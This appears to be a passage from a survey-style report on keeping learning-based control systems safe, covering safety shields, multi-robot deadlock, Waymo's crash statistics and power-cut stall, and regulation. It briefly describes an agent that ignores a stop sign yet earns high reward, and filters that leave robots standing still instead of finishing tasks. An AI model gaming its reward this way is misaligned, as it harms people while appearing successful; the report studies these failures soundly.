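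The braking model treats θ and φ as constant, so its bounds can only tighten. If a shield established a braking rate of 7 m/s² on a dry morning, it would still use that figure when rain began. For a train on a track of unknown slope, Feng and colleagues instead assume a limit on how quickly the slope can change, so the bound loosens as the train moves away from its last measurement. If designers assumed that a car's braking rate could fall by up to 0.03 m/s² per metre, a shield that had established 7 m/s² could rely on only 4 m/s² after 100 metres.

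The linear formula could also cause a car's shield to overestimate the available braking. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² works equally well on wet and dry roads, because the tyres slip only when braking requires more grip than the road provides. Measurements from gentle braking on a wet road would therefore suggest that the full 8 m/s² was available.

Kwon and colleagues' shield infers changes in friction, mass and gravity from recent motion. It samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and subtracts a safety margin based on recent prediction errors. It then chooses among the highest-scoring actions that still look safe. If none look safe, it takes the highest-scoring one.

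The guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average rate of unsafe steps. If the prediction error exceeds its margin with a probability of at most δ, the rate is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where ε̄ allows for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. Kwon and colleagues set δ to 2%. With ε̄ = 0, a robot making 20 decisions a second could still have an unsafe step every 2.5 seconds on average. With ε̄ = 1, the bound is 100% and rules out nothing. The theorem shows only that some value between 0 and 1 exists, and Kwon and colleagues say that guaranteeing zero would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

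Simulated tests of the shield included physical values outside the training range. Combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, the shield balanced reward and safety better than the alternatives, but runs took about 5% to 45% longer to compute. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if people trust the guarantee in conditions that the model's data did not cover.

Corsi and colleagues address a different change, in which a robot discovers new obstacles as it moves. They prepare one shield per possible obstacle, then combine the relevant ones during the run by keeping only the actions that all of them permit and removing any dead ends. Preparing a shield in advance for every combination of ten possible obstacles would take 1,024 shields. The robot stayed safe in every simulated run.

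The shield treats everything beyond the robot's sensor range as unsafe. A car whose sensors reach 40 metres ahead would have to stay below about 25 m/s on a dry road and 18 m/s on a wet one, even if the road beyond was empty. Each update took up to a few seconds, and the method assumes that obstacles do not move.

### One shield for all, or one each?

A single central shield can check the combined actions of all the robots, but its model grows exponentially with the number of robots. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), researchers could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. They then used several smaller shields, which scaled better and still prevented all collisions in four grid-world tests. Each smaller shield guards part of the map, and robots join or leave it as they cross its borders, as *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement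 Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) explains. In a later variation, the shields of nearby robots merge temporarily.

Giving each robot its own shield requires less computation than using one shield for all of them, but actions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose two cars drive towards each other at 20 m/s on a dry, narrow road, 40 metres apart, and each car's shield treats the other car as parked. A car that holds its speed for another 0.1 seconds and then brakes will stop within 27 metres, so both shields allow it. But the two cars together need 50 metres to stop, so they collide even if both brake immediately.

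A safe alternative is to let each car use only half the gap between them. Both cars then brake early enough, but a car must stop halfway even when the other is parked.

Two robots at a doorway lose some safe options in a similar way. Either robot can safely go while the other waits, but they cannot both go. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method by Melcer and colleagues that starts from one safe combination of actions and permits a robot another action only if every resulting combination is safe. If the method starts with both robots waiting and then lets robot A go, it can never let robot B go from that position. The central shield would allow B to go while A waits, but with this method B may wait forever if A breaks down beside the doorway.

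The contract-based method prepares and verifies several sets of permissions in advance, and agents learn which to use. At the doorway, one set could give priority to A and another to B.

### When robots block one another

Two robots can also get stuck if each robot's shield forbids entering the doorway while the other robot is near it. In this *deadlock*, both robots wait without violating a safety rule, and neither finishes its task.

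Elnagdi (2026), in *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, tested teams of wheeled robots, each with its own safety filter. The robots had to move the centre of their formation to a target while keeping set distances from one another. Each filter predicted its robot's movement several steps ahead and looked for an action that was close to the policy's choice and kept the robot away from two neighbours and the nearest obstacle. The table gives results for three simulated robots in 1,000 trials without obstacles. MADDPG is the method used to train the data-gathering drones.

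| Method | Reached the target | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elnagdi's method with filters | 99.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Same method, filters removed after training | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0% |
| MADDPG without filters | 9.5% | 57.7% | 32.8% |
| MADDPG trained and tested with filters | 10.4% | 0% | 89.6% |

The filters eliminated MADDPG's collisions but hardly helped its robots reach the target. In most runs that would have ended in a crash, the robots came to a standstill instead.

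Elnagdi then tested his own method with larger teams, using the policy trained on three robots. In 100 trials for each team size, teams of three reached 99% of their goals, teams of five 91% and teams of eight 70%. No robots collided, but the share of trials that ran out of time rose from 1% to 30%. Elnagdi attributes this to the filters' caution and to unfamiliar situations where robots blocked each other's paths. The test does not show how much each contributed.

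The filters penalize closeness but do not forbid it, so the absence of collisions in the tests does not prove that collisions are impossible. Even with a true collision rate of 3%, about one in twenty sets of 100 trials would have no collisions. Elnagdi also tested three physical robots twice from each of five starting arrangements, again without collisions. When the robots started face to face, they turned and moved one after another.

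A fixed right-of-way rule could resolve some deadlocks, but it is another convention that every robot must follow. Elnagdi suggests training with moving obstacles and predicting where nearby robots will go.

### Is stopping always safe?

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road, including in the middle of junctions, where other cars had to swerve around them.

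According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. During a power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended the service and told its cars to pull over. Its account does not mention reinforcement learning, so the incident is evidence about backup procedures rather than learned policies.

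A confirmation check works well if few cars need one at the same time. Suppose the confirmation service can answer 80 requests a minute and normally receives 20. If a power cut raises demand to 120, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next car waits five minutes for an answer. The cars all need help for the same reason, just as identical policies can fail together, so tests with one car would not reveal the problem.

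The braking proof does not cover this harm either. It defines safety as not passing a certain point, so a car that stops in a junction for an hour and blocks an ambulance still counts as safe. Designers would have to include where the car stops in the definition of safety, so that the backup controller kept a route to the kerb open as well as enough distance to brake. They would also have to decide what the car should do if it cannot reach the kerb.

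Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was smaller. It is now giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should leave fewer cars stranded, but it also means relying more on the car's own decisions at junctions where it would previously have requested confirmation.

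## How can a changing system be shown to be safe enough?

The simplest evidence that a vehicle is safe is a long distance without an accident. Suppose accidents happen independently, at an average rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is

e^(−λn)

If the accident rate λ were higher than 3/n, the probability of driving n kilometres without an accident would be below e⁻³, or about 5%. After n kilometres without an accident, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n. The same rule works for runs, so if the delivery robot completes 3,000 runs without tipping over, it has probably met the operator's limit of one fall in a thousand.

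Deaths are so rare that a fleet would have to drive very far to show that it is safe enough. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic*, 2026). To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 273 million miles (439 million kilometres) without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation reached almost the same figure in 2016. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance also changes with the death rate used for comparison, and at the 2024 rate of 1.19, 252 million miles would have been enough.

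NHTSA's rate is based on deaths, but a fleet usually records the fatal crashes its cars were in. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a closer benchmark. On ordinary roads in four urban areas where Waymo operates, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. This rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, is higher than NHTSA's partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car. Against this benchmark, 136 million miles would be enough.

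### Two assumptions that change breaks

The calculation is valid only if future driving resembles the test. Waymo notes that its comparison cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its record there is not evidence of how safely its cars drive on snow. Suppose a car never causes a death on clear roads but causes 20 deaths per 100 million miles on snow. It could pass the 273-million-mile test in a warm city. In a city where a tenth of the driving is on snow, it would cause 2 deaths per 100 million miles, almost twice the national average.

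The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks, each version drives 16 million miles. Even if no one dies, the upper bound on a version's death rate is about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 times the national rate. A version with ten times the national death rate would still have a 17% chance of going four weeks without a death. If a policy learns continuously, the count of miles starts again with every update.

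Miles driven by an old version count as evidence for a new one only if the two behave alike. Engineers can test both versions on the same recorded situations and examine each difference in behavior, but small differences can matter a lot, as they did in Anisimov and colleagues' Frozen Lake experiment.

Most of Waymo's safety research pools the miles driven by different releases, because separating them would weaken the statistics. Waymo argues that the combined record supports the approval process that every new release has to pass. This is reasonable, but evidence for the process then has to be counted in releases rather than miles. If 20 releases in a row were acceptable, the chance that the next one is not could still be as high as 14%, even if it is no more ambitious than the others.

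Yearly crash rates provide a rough check on whether a system stays safe as it changes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, counting only crashes that a person might have reported to the police. Mileage roughly quadrupled between the two years, and the expansion and new software did not make the crash rate noticeably worse. The 2023 figure comes from only 16 crashes, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

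### Evidence that needs fewer miles

Developers can test a new version of driving software in thousands of simulated situations before it reaches the road. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had involved human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

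The main weakness of testing in simulation is the simulated traffic. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) examined the two leading entries in a 2024 competition to imitate human road users. The simulated cars collided in 5–6% of scenes, although the recorded drivers rarely or never did. At that rate, a test of 10,000 scenes would leave engineers with at least 500 collisions to sort through, and the few that revealed a fault in their own car would be easy to miss. The study's own agents, trained by self-play, had a combined collision and off-road rate of less than 0.8%, but they may not follow human conventions.

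Engineers can also search for failures deliberately. Zolfagharian developed STARLA, a method that searches for *functional faults*, in which an agent reaches an unsafe state. A car that ignores a stop sign to arrive sooner has a functional fault but earns a high reward, so its reward would not reveal the problem. STARLA starts with a collection of runs, estimates which are close to a fault, and recombines and alters those runs over many generations. It found more faults than random testing in two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill.

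A search for failures can prove that a fault exists, but it cannot provide an accident rate, because it favours runs that are likely to fail. If it finds nothing, the faults may lie in cases it did not test. KataGo's hand-made defence worked against the attack its developers knew about but failed against new ones.

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose a network with a single unit sets the delivery robot's speed to max(0, 2d − 1), where d is the distance to an obstacle in metres. For any d up to 0.5, 2d − 1 is zero or negative, so the speed is 0, which proves that the robot stops at every distance up to half a metre. Each such unit has two cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues found a way to avoid checking most of them. They applied it to networks of that size designed to prevent collisions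 between drones and other aircraft, proving several properties and finding an input that violated another.

Networks that process camera images are far larger. A proof about the network also cannot establish that the distance sensor is accurate. It normally covers only one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat it after every update.

A staged release limits the harm from faults that earlier tests missed. The engineers on Interstate 24 ran their policy on live data before they let it control the signs, and Waymo has opened its service city by city. But early stages provide little evidence about rare events. By the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had been in two possibly police-reportable crashes in Austin, in just over half a million miles. Teoh and colleagues put this at 3% above the human rate, but with only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an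 eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

A *safety case* is a structured argument that combines these kinds of evidence. The top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk". The company divides this goal into possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses the evidence before deployment. It checks the argument against the crash record after deployment.

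A safety case can also show which evidence is still valid after an update. For example, engineers might argue that the delivery robot rarely falls because its sensors detect wheel slip and its policy then avoids the ramp. If they updated the policy, the sensor tests would still count, but they would have to test the robot's choice of route again.

The main weakness is that the developer writes the safety argument and may leave out a hazard. For example, a developer who considered only one car at a time could have missed the backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut.

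### How often do driverless cars crash?

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the largest peer-reviewed comparison so far, covering 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The researchers work for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues are independent of the company, but their study has not yet completed peer review. The table adds Waymo's latest figures.

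| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, to December 2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes |

These are large differences, and several methods agree on them. None of the comparisons covers freeways, and none shows what reinforcement learning contributed.

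A common objection to comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers is that companies must report very minor incidents, while people often do not report real crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 of 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars. This gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The judgement is subjective, but Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 incidents belonged in the count.

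Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because nobody inside them can get hurt. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 48% of the Waymo cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the size of this effect across several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. When empty driverless cars are excluded, the first figure rises to 44%, so they explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

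Other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate comparable crash rates, so Jang compares the types of crashes instead. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This comparison cannot show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

Evidence about deaths is weaker. Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that "no one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet". Waymo also says it has too few miles for a statistical result. At the human rate from Teoh and colleagues' study, a fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. It could show a lower rate with 95% confidence only if it had been in at most one. Waymo's figures imply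 about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with the 58 its benchmark predicts, but Waymo does not publish the deaths separately.

Another objection is that driverless cars make mistakes that people would not. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a critic, Zipper, who mentions cars that drove into floodwater and through an active crime scene. The article answers that what matters is how often each kind of dangerous mistake happens. That is a good answer for mistakes that end in a collision, because the crash rate includes them, but the rate omits cases such as a car blocking an ambulance without touching anything. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match how police records count vehicles.

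Even a correct comparison with human drivers does not establish what is safe enough. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so an autonomous fleet that is safer than that average is not necessarily "safe".

### A child outside a school

In 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. An online news report, *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), says the car was travelling at about 17 miles per hour when it braked. Waymo said the car had slowed to about 6 miles per hour before the impact.

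Assuming the car braked at 8 m/s², it would have stopped just in time if it had been going about one mile per hour slower. The cause could therefore be the speed the car chose, late detection of the child, or the child appearing too close to avoid. Neither Teoh and colleagues nor the news report identifies a cause in the software or says whether a learned policy chose the speed. Without that information, other developers cannot tell whether their systems have the same weakness.

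### Do the rules allow learning in service?

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as an algorithm that copes badly with an unusual scene. It calls for developers to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and keep monitoring after release. This suits learned policies, but the standard relies on engineers evaluating a function before they release it and provides no way to approve a policy that keeps updating itself.

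UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, and Regulation 156 covers software updates. Manufacturers must go back to the authorities before releasing an update that affects anything the authorities approved. This procedure would hardly work for a policy whose weights change every few minutes. Drafts of a broader UN regulation on automated driving add requirements for a safety case and in-service monitoring.

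The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that are frozen at the time of approval and excludes learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap treats "learned" and "learning" systems as separate safety problems.

The EU AI Act is the only one of these that specifically provides for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification and need no new assessment. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, and cars and aircraft mostly come under their own legislation, so this provision has not yet been tested in practice. To use it, a provider would have to state beforehand how far its policy may change and show that every version within that range is acceptable. Anisimov and colleagues' limits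 on each weight are an early attempt to calculate such a range, but so far only for small problems.
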